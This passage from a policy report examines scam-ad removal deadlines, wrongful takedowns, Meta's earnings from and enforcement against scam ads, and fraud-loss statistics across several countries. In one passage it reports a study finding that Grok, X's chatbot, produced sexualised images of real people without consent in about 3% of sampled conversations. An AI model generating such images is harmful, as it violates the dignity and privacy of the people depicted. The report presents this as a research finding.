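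The likely reason is that the law treated the two kinds of report differently. A US platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from copyright claims, while Section 230 shielded X if it ignored a privacy report. X's copyright team may instead have been better staffed, but legal risk gives a company a reason to staff that team well. The experiment was small and covered only one platform, so this is early evidence.

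Meta also seems to act faster on scam ads where it can be fined for missing a deadline. In Taiwan, which has such fines, Meta says it nearly always acts in time. In Germany, where the law requires only "expeditious" action, it took weeks to act on some of Finanzfluss's reports. The comparison is uneven, because it sets Meta's average performance in Taiwan against its worst cases in Germany, and Taiwanese officials had already checked the reports they sent.

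Later research is less encouraging about whether such laws reduce the harm itself. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people made sexual deepfakes. The study did not measure the speed of removal, and such forums may respond differently from a large company with advertisers and lawyers.

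Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, had generated an image. About 3% produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The researchers collected the conversations in February and March 2026, before platforms had to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule. Repeating the 2024 experiment now would directly test the act's effect on removal speed. If X removed images reported under the act as fast as those reported under copyright law, the new legal duty would be the likely reason.

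### Lawful posts caught by fast rules

India also provides the most striking evidence of wrongful removal. On 25 November 2026 an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated removal rule. The petition lists posts that Meta made unavailable in India, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of the party leader Rahul Gandhi. According to the petition, the posts share only Gandhi's name or photograph. Each notice cited an automated system, and none cited a court order or government direction. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

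Meta calls the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. The errors may occur because the software matches images rather than whole posts. If officials once ordered Meta to remove a post with a particular photograph of Gandhi, the software would match every later post with that photograph, whatever the caption. A similar rule for scam ads could hurt Reid, because if a fraudster spliced genuine clips into a fake, the software could block the original programme too.

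Instagram took down videos about Supreme Court proceedings by LiveLaw, a legal news site, which has brought its own challenge to the rule. According to *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026), the Instagram account of the satirical Cockroach Janta Party became temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on 20 July 2026. The party's founder blamed the prime minister. These cases show that the system makes mistakes or that officials can misuse it, but nobody has measured how often. If 1% of the 5.44 million restrictions Meta made in six months were wrong, that would be 54,400 items.

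As safeguards, India's rule requires platforms to provide "appropriate human oversight" and regularly review the tools for accuracy and bias. But a platform has only three hours to act on an order, which leaves little time to question it, and it risks losing its legal immunity if it refuses.

Private notices can also be mistaken or dishonest. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied a sample of copyright notices, most of them sent to Google. Nearly a third were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work. In 2023 Google sued people it accused of using false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to push competitors out of its search results. A fraudster could likewise report an honest rival's ad, or a news report that exposes the scam.

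The law can penalize people who send false notices. Chinese law makes the sender of a wrong notice liable for the harm it causes. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must suspend processing reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. The TAKE IT DOWN Act instead protects the platform from liability when it removes an image in good faith, even if the removal was a mistake, according to a summary on Mondaq.

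Most of this evidence is about ordinary posts, and wrongly removing an ad usually does less harm than wrongly removing a post. Ofcom accepts the risk of wrongly removing some ads partly because they are mainly commercial. A vitamin company whose ad disappears for a day loses sales but can run the ad again, while a political party that loses its posts during an election cannot recover the lost campaign time.

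### What would settle the trade-off

In the earlier example, cutting the deadline from 24 hours to three prevents 210,000 views of the scam ad. Suppose, using invented figures, that one viewer in 100,000 loses €5,000 and that each honest advertiser whose ad the platform suspends by mistake loses €300. The shorter deadline then prevents €10,500 in fraud losses, so it is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 35 extra mistaken suspensions for each scam ad removed. But if the fraudster replaces the ad at once, the shorter deadline prevents no losses, and any extra mistaken suspension makes it harmful overall.

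To judge faster removal, regulators would need to know how many views scam ads get before and after the first report, how soon replacements appear, and how many honest ads platforms suspend for each scam they catch. Some of this information is already in the EU's ad libraries, which must keep the dates an ad ran and the number of people it reached even after the ad is removed. Researchers could use those entries to estimate how long scam ads last, if the platform's stated reason for removal identifies them as scams.

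The EU's public database of moderation decisions can show when a platform acted, but it does not record views. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days and found that a substantial share were inconsistent, with X's entries the worst.

Taiwan's proposed rules would have platforms publish the average time they take to handle fraudulent ads. That figure would be more useful if platforms measured it from when an ad first appears rather than from when they are notified. Many advertisers never appeal, so an outside body could estimate wrongful removals by reviewing a random sample of suspended ads.

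A platform could also test the deadline directly by randomly assigning confirmed reports to a two-hour or a 24-hour queue and counting views of both the original ads and any replacements. If faster removal reduced total views by much less than the saved hours would predict, the fraudsters were replacing their ads, and banning the fraudsters would do more good than shortening the deadline.

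## Would larger penalties change what platforms do?

How carefully a platform checks advertisers and how fast it removes their ads depend partly on what it would lose by doing less. The best evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in late 2025, in stories reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta expected to pay up to $1 billion in fines over scam ads, but it was earning about $7 billion a year from the most suspicious ones.

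### What Meta earned from scam ads

Meta's staff made several estimates, which measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Projected income from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods and services |
| About $7 billion a year | "Higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud |
| $3.5 billion every six months | Scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those that impersonate a public figure or brand |
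| 15 billion a day | Times that Meta's services showed users a "higher risk" scam ad |

The fake video of Anna Reid belongs in the third row. The last row equals between four and five such ads a day for each of Meta's roughly 3.35 billion daily users at the time.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said that Meta had later reached a lower number, which he declined to give. The estimate could also be too low, because a count based on Meta's rules would miss scams that don't break them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included ads for fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as large technology companies.

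Meta would also lose less by removing scam ads than it earns from them, because other ads would fill the empty slots. In the earlier auction example, the fake video was worth 8p to Meta and a real bank's ad 5p, so removing the fake would cost Meta about 3p. Meta tells investors that its work against illicit ads reduces its revenue, but the loss is probably well below $7 billion a year.

### How far Meta was willing to go

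According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95% certain that the advertiser is a fraudster. If 1,000 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudsters, Meta would ban none of them, so about 900 fraudsters would keep advertising and about 100 honest businesses would avoid a wrongful ban. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business (95 to 5). A larger penalty for showing scam ads would make each fraudster cost Meta more, which would give it a reason to lower the threshold.

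Below the threshold, Meta makes suspected fraudsters pay more to win an auction, a practice its staff call "penalty bids". If the penalty halved the fake video's score from 8p to 4p, the bank's ad would win, but the fraudster could still beat it by raising the bid from £4 to just over £5 per sign-up. Stone said tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But a fraudster who pays the higher price still reaches Peter, and Meta earns more from the ad than before.

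Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders, or "High Value Accounts," could receive more than 500 strikes and stay open.

The documents also state that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's removal of four fraudulent campaigns in 2025 supports him. The campaigns had brought in $67 million a month, so losing that income for just over two months would have used up the whole allowance, unless other ads replaced it.

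Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers is better evidence that revenue held enforcement back. In 2024, about 19% of its $18 billion in Chinese ad sales came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in six months. Meta disbanded the team after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, weighed in, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But when an employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of the banned ads, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

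Meta planned to reduce its income from banned ads from 10.1% of revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. But its total revenue is growing quickly. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reports revenue of $181.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and a company forecast of $73 billion to $76 billion for the last quarter. Six per cent of the year's total would be about $15 billion, almost as much as the $16 billion in banned-ad income projected for 2024.

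### The largest possible fines

| Law or order | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | What that could mean for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | In force | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | About $12.1 billion on 2025 revenue |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Duties on fraudulent ads not yet in force | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | About $20.1 billion on 2025 revenue |
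| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | Main duties due on 31 March 2027 | Can exceed A$50 million in the higher tier | Depends on the breach |
| Germany, Finanzfluss judgment | Not final | €250,000 per violation | Up to €65 million for 260 violations, about as many as Finanzfluss reported in one month |

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, up from $164.5 billion in 2024. That growth raised its maximum EU fine from $9.9 billion to $12.1 billion, and a decision based on 2026 revenue could bring a fine of about $15 billion.

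The EU maximum is therefore larger than a year's worldwide revenue from "higher risk" scam ads. But Meta did not expect to pay anything close to it. If the company saw a one-in-ten chance of a $12.1 billion fine, the expected one-time cost would be $1.2 billion, compared with $7 billion in revenue every year. A document from November 2024 concluded that revenue from the legally riskiest ads would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". It added that Meta's leaders had decided they would do more to vet advertisers only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

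Governments have not asked for the maximum fine either. In August 2026 Poland's digital affairs minister asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million (about $291 million), according to Xinhua's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026). Meta earns that much from "higher risk" scam ads in about 15 days.

Penalties in the United States may have changed Meta's expectations since then. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico court ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy, according to 三立新聞網's *史上罕見天價罰款！Meta遭判賠250億美元 法官揭違法內幕*. Meta plans to appeal. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that a $9.89 billion charge for settling with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health helped cut the company's quarterly operating profit by 37%. Neither case was about scam ads, but both make the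 $1 billion estimate look low now that Rhode Island and other governments are suing over fraud.

### Why Taiwan's threat worked

Taiwan got results by threatening a much smaller fine, $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. According to Carrier Management, ads that broke Meta's rules against false advertising and banned products brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, or 18% of Meta's ad revenue there. Fines on 1,900 ads would have equaled a year of that income.

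The same figures imply that Meta's total ad sales in Taiwan were about $1.9 billion a year. If its profit margin there matched its overall margin of 42%, fines on about 4,400 ads would have wiped out its annual profit in Taiwan. The government's software had flagged more than 77,000 suspected investment scam ads in a single week of 2024. Meta's staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and the company complied.

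The threat worked partly because the total fine would grow with every ad, so Meta could not treat it as a fixed cost of doing business. Even a small chance of a fine could also make an ad unprofitable. Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* cites research on an investment scam that used deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. Its advertisers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 Meta ads in a month, or about £84 (roughly $100) each. If an ad earns Meta $100 and can bring a $180,000 fine, showing it loses money on average once the chance of a fine exceeds one in 1,800.

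Complying also cost Meta little, because it recovered much of the lost revenue abroad. The threat of fines alone may not have made Meta comply, since the government could also have slowed or blocked its services.

The effect was still visible in November 2025, when Reuters ran the test ads that Judge Seeborg later cited in *Bouck*. Meta showed them in the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil, but its system did not let the reporter choose Taiwan or Singapore.

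The fines Taiwan has actually imposed are small. They totaled about $590,000 in 2025, or roughly 15 hours' worth of the $342 million. Meta had already started verifying advertisers, and the fines were for other failures. The largest was NT$15 million for 23 cases in which Facebook did not disclose who had paid for an ad, or about $22,000 a case, according to the Taipei Times. Another fine, for 77 ads that Meta had failed to remove in time, came to about $1,100 an ad, based on figures in the Taipei Times.

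In September 2026, opposition lawmakers complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 a case and urged the ministry to use its NT$100 million maximum, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. Paying fines that small may be cheaper than hiring people to remove ads sooner. The maximum is likely to deter platforms less if the regulator rarely imposes it.

### What liability for losses could cost

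One internal Meta analysis estimated that rules making the company liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Reuters did not report whether this was a yearly figure. The estimate is more than nine times the fines Meta expected. Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its 2025 ranking of company risks.

Suppose Meta owed $9.3 billion a year and verification cut the losses by 29%, the largest fall in scam ads in its own tests. Meta would save about $2.7 billion a year, more than the $2 billion it estimated the checks would cost worldwide. The savings would not also cover the sales Meta feared losing, which could reach $7.9 billion a year, though not all of those sales are in Europe.

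The rules now on their way are much narrower than those whose cost Meta's staff estimated. The EU's Payment Services Regulation, which awaits a final vote, would make platforms pay only when they leave reported content up. In Britain, platforms pay nothing towards victims' losses. Meta's exposure is therefore probably far below $9.3 billion.

### How large penalties could backfire

A platform that fears heavy fines may ban too many advertisers. Suppose Meta lowered its threshold for banning advertisers from 95% to 80% certainty of fraud. Of every 1,000 advertisers it then banned who had an 85% chance of being fraudsters, about 150 would be honest. In Taiwan, Meta had to restore a batch of accounts that it had wrongly suspended in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026), though that mistake may have had nothing to do with the fraud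 law. Regulators could limit the damage by also penalising platforms that fail to correct wrongful bans quickly.

Larger penalties could also lead platforms to leave a country. Meta stayed in Taiwan because complying cost less than leaving or paying the fines, but a country with a tenth of Taiwan's ad sales would have less bargaining power. A platform might instead stop selling the riskiest kind of ad. Meta ended political advertising in the EU in October 2025 rather than comply with new transparency rules. If it did the same with financial ads, users would be safer, but small honest firms would lose a cheap way to find customers. Platforms would have less reason to leave if fines were based on the revenue they earn in the country rather than set at a large fixed sum.

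Honest advertisers would pay about 1% more if Meta passed on the whole $2 billion cost of verification, since its advertising revenue was $196 billion in 2025. But removing fraudsters from ad auctions would push prices down, because honest advertisers would have fewer rivals to outbid. A one-off fine for past conduct is harder to pass on, since it does not change what anyone bids.

### What Meta's documents can show about other platforms

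Platforms other than Meta probably face a similar temptation, because any platform that sells ads by auction earns money from fraudsters who bid. In ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Agustín Reyna, the head of the European consumer group BEUC, called scam ads a "systemic issue" and urged the EU to investigate other large platforms too.

But the documents do not show how strongly other companies respond to that temptation, and some evidence suggests that Meta was unusually tolerant of scams. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on its services than on Google. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found TikTok "stricter" and said Google required thorough identity checks.

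Public figures are not enough to tell whether Google or Meta is better at removing scam ads, because no platform publishes the share of its ads that are scams. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million in 2025 by early November. It takes this as a sign that Meta does worse, but Google may have received more scam ads.

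Google also began to verify all its advertisers in 2020, before Taiwan or the EU had threatened fines of this size, so penalties are not the only thing that can change what a platform does. Meta's staff saw Google's decision as a threat in its own right because it was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations".

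## Have losses to impersonation fraud fallen?

Reported losses rose in the United States and Australia in 2025 but fell in Singapore in the first half of 2026. Most of these official totals cover all scams, not just impersonation fraud. The main British and Australian duties on scam ads and the EU's new payment rules had not taken effect by December 2026, so earlier changes in losses don't show whether those rules work.

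### Britain

Ofcom estimates that people in the UK lose £206 million to £230 million a year to fraudulent paid ads. (One passage of its analysis gives the upper figure as £222 million, but multiplying its inputs gives £230 million.) In a 2024 survey, 7.8% of participants had at some point lost money to such an ad, which implies 3.6 million to 4 million victims among users of the largest platforms. The survey did not ask when they lost it, so Ofcom assumed the victims were spread evenly over 20 years and multiplied the yearly number by an average loss of £1,137.

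An average over 20 years cannot show whether losses are falling now. It also depends heavily on the period chosen, since assuming ten years instead would double the number of victims a year. Fewer than 1% of people who had engaged with a fraudulent ad reported losing £10,000 or more, but their losses make up about half of the average loss. Ofcom counted every loss above £20,000 as £20,000, although Money Saving Expert had told it about one person who lost £500,000 to an ad impersonating Martin Lewis.

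Banks' data are more regular but less specific. Ofcom cites figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, showing that investment scams made up 38% of losses to bank transfer scams in the first half of 2025, and that 96% of investment scams began online. "Online" here includes email, dating apps and ordinary posts as well as ads.

### Australia

Australia has a longer series of loss figures. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) adds up losses reported to Scamwatch (the centre's public website), the police, banks, an identity-theft charity and the financial markets regulator, and removes duplicates where it can.

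| Year | Reported losses | What changed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8 billion | Telecoms companies already had a code against scam calls |
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion | The code began to cover scam texts in July |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion | The National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July |
| 2024 | A$2.0 billion | No new duty on platforms |
| 2025 | A$2.18 billion | Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February, but its main duties had not begun |

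Losses fell by about 30% from their peak before the framework required anything of platforms, so phone companies' work is a more likely cause. They blocked 492.7 million scam calls in 2025, and losses reported to Scamwatch from scams that began with a call fell from A$107.2 million to A$72.5 million that year.

Losses from scams that began online rose from A$130.1 million to A$158.5 million over the same period, which offset about four fifths of the fall in phone losses. Some fraudsters may have moved from phone networks, which had a binding code, to platforms, which did not, but the totals cannot show whether the same people ran both kinds of scam. CHOICE's *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply* (2026) warns that criminals are moving to online contact methods that the framework will not cover.

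Social media accounted for more than half of the online losses in 2024, at A$69.5 million, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2025* (2025). Social media losses rose another 30% in early 2025, according to Broker News' *Businesses urged to step up as Australians lose $119m to scams*. The centre's annual report for 2025 combined social media with websites and apps, which makes the trend on platforms harder to follow.

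Scamwatch losses in the first quarter of 2026 were 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*, but the centre cautions against reading a trend into one quarter.

### The United States

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public, recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*. Complaints rose 17%, to just over a million. These figures cover all online crime, including data breaches. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses. IC3 lists investment schemes as the largest category, at $8.6 billion.

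For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. But investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, account for 71% of the AI losses and only 41% of all losses, so the higher average does not prove that AI makes fraud more effective.

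The AI count also covers much more than impersonation ads. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of victims' relatives alongside videos of public figures. There is no earlier count to compare it with.

The Federal Trade Commission has a figure more directly tied to platforms, which puts losses to scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion in 2025, more than half of it from investment fraud, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *FTC*. This figure, too, includes scams that began with posts or messages rather than ads.

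In 2025, neither the United States nor Australia required platforms to check ads for scams, yet losses rose by 26% in the United States and 8% in Australia. A similar gap between a country with that requirement and one without it would therefore be weak evidence that the requirement affected losses.

### Taiwan, Singapore, the EU and China

Investment fraud in Taiwan fell from 186 cases a day to 90 in the first months after platforms had to verify all advertisers. The government announced this as a 48% fall, but 90 is 48% of 186, so the fall was 52%. Other fraud fell by only 20%, from 314 cases a day to 250, according to TVBS News.

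Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the ad rule might explain. If investment fraud had also fallen by 20%, there would still have been about 148 cases a day. The actual number was 58 lower, so something must have reduced investment fraud in particular. Verification is a plausible cause, but Taiwan had also tightened its rules on cryptocurrency firms, which investment fraudsters often use. The government credited its whole anti-fraud strategy, which included having hairdressers warn their customers. These figures count cases rather than money lost, and they end before shopping scams rose.

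Singapore, which also requires Meta to verify advertisers, publishes the amount of money lost to scams. Losses fell from more than S$500 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of about 18% or more (Chua, 2026, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*). The total includes scams that have little to do with impersonation ads, such as those involving the sale of Pokémon cards.

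For the EU, Ofcom cites a 2020 European Commission survey in which online ads accounted for 11% of people's experiences of scams and fraud. That figure predates the Digital Services Act and measures a share of incidents rather than money lost. China's enforcement figures count removed posts and penalised accounts, so they do not measure losses either.

### When each rule began

| Place | Rule | Start | Latest figures above | Could they show the rule's effect? |
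|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Online Safety Act duties on fraudulent ads | Not in force; final codes due by mid-2027 | 2024 survey; bank data to mid-2025 | No |
| Australia | Main duties of the Scams Prevention Framework | 31 March 2027 | First quarter of 2026 | No |
| EU | Payment Services Regulation | About October 2028 if adopted on schedule | 2020 survey | No |
| EU | Digital Services Act risk duties | 2023 for the largest platforms | 2020 survey | No |
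| US | No federal duty to check ads for scams | None | 2025 | Only as a comparison |
| Taiwan | Universal advertiser verification | 1 January 2025 | Cases a day to March 2025 | In part |
| China | Labels on synthetic media | 1 September 2025 | Posts removed, not losses | No |

Online losses in Australia rose by 22% in 2025, after Parliament passed the framework. A rule can have some effect before it starts, because companies may prepare early, but the rise suggests this did not happen on a large scale.

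### Why totals can mislead

A rule that reduces fraud can still increase reported fraud if it encourages more victims to come forward. According to Ofcom, fewer than one in seven frauds in England and Wales are reported to the police or the national reporting service. Suppose 700 people lose money and one in seven reports it, making 100 reports. A new rule then cuts the number of victims to 560 but offers them a chance of compensation, so one in four now reports. Reports rise to 140 even though fraud has fallen by 20%. Australia's framework could have this effect because it will give victims a free way to claim from platforms.

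Estimates that try to correct for under-reporting also have problems. In 2026, an estimate of New Zealand's annual scam losses fell from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million in a year, but the online safety charity Netsafe and its partner had changed their method, and the new figure was based on 90 survey answers (News Wire, *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe*, 2026). The share of adults who had encountered a scam rose only from 82% to 83%.

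No data series can reliably separate AI fakes from other frauds. The FBI relies on victims to mention AI, and the better the fake, the less likely the victim is to notice it. Publicity about deepfakes could also lead more people to mention AI even if fraudsters used it no more than before. The FBI believes its count may be too low.

Losses can also move out of the category that a rule targets. Peter first saw an ad, but an agent then phoned him, so he might tell Scamwatch that the scam began with a call. The investors in *Bouck* could have named either Facebook or WhatsApp. In 2025 cryptocurrency overtook bank transfers as the payment method with the largest losses reported to Scamwatch, at A$121.3 million, so a series built only on bank transfers would miss a growing share of losses. And if Meta shows an ad abroad after blocking it in Taiwan, any resulting loss appears in another country's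 statistics, if it is recorded at all.

Finally, a fall in the number of scams need not mean a fall in losses. Australian text messages show this clearly:

| Scams by text message, reported to Scamwatch | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 77,365 | 29,058 | −62% |
| Losses | A$14.0 million | A$17.9 million | +28% |
| Losses per report | A$181 | A$616 | More than tripled |

Most people who report a scam text have not lost anything, so blocking millions of crude messages can cut reports without saving much money. A few large losses to job, investment and phishing scams then pushed the total up. Similarly, if a platform removes thousands of clumsy fake ads but misses a few convincing videos of Anna Reid, a count of scam ads like Taiwan's could fall steeply while losses grow.

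That does not mean that scams in general are becoming rarer but larger. In 2025, more people lost money, but each typically lost less. Among people who lost money, the average loss fell by 17%, to about A$11,900, and the median fell from A$500 to A$400. Switzer (2026), in *Scam reports fall but losses rise*, writes that fewer Australians are reporting scams but those who do are losing more than ever. Losses per Scamwatch report did rise by 31%, to A$1,668, but that average includes reports from people who lost nothing.

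### A study that could answer the question

The British and Australian duties on ads and the EU's payment rules have not yet taken effect, so no study can have measured how they affect losses. Taiwan's rule is old enough to study, but the evidence so far comes from the government that made it and from Meta's internal tests, which measured ads rather than losses.

Filling the gap with surveys alone would be difficult. Ofcom's figures imply that about 0.4% of users lose money to a fraudulent ad each year. Researchers would need to survey about 40,000 people before the rule and another 40,000 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 29% fall, the largest in Meta's tests. For a 10% fall, the smallest that Ofcom assumed its codes would bring, they would need about 380,000 people each time.

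Banks already see far more victims than that. They could ask every customer who reports a scam which platform it began on and whether it began with a paid ad, a post or a message, and record the answers. Researchers could then compare countries that adopt the same check on advertisers at different times. One opportunity is Google's licence check on financial advertisers, which it extended to 24 more European countries in June 2026, bringing the total to 42, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code* (2026).

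Suppose monthly losses to investment scams that began with a Google ad fell from €10 million to €6 million in the 24 new countries, and from €10 million to €9 million in the 18 where the check already applied. The check would account for about €3 million of the fall in the new countries. If losses that began on other platforms rose by €2 million more in the new countries than in the other 18, the net reduction in losses would be only €1 million.

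The study would have to report the number of victims as well as the amount lost, because a few very large losses can hide a real change. It would also need a small yearly survey to check whether victims had become more likely to tell their bank.

All of this depends on collecting data before a rule starts, and Australia has less than four months left to do so. Scamwatch introduced simpler categories on 1 January 2026, so it will have 15 months of comparable reports when the framework's duties begin. Those reports will help to judge the rules on ads only if they distinguish paid ads from everything else online.
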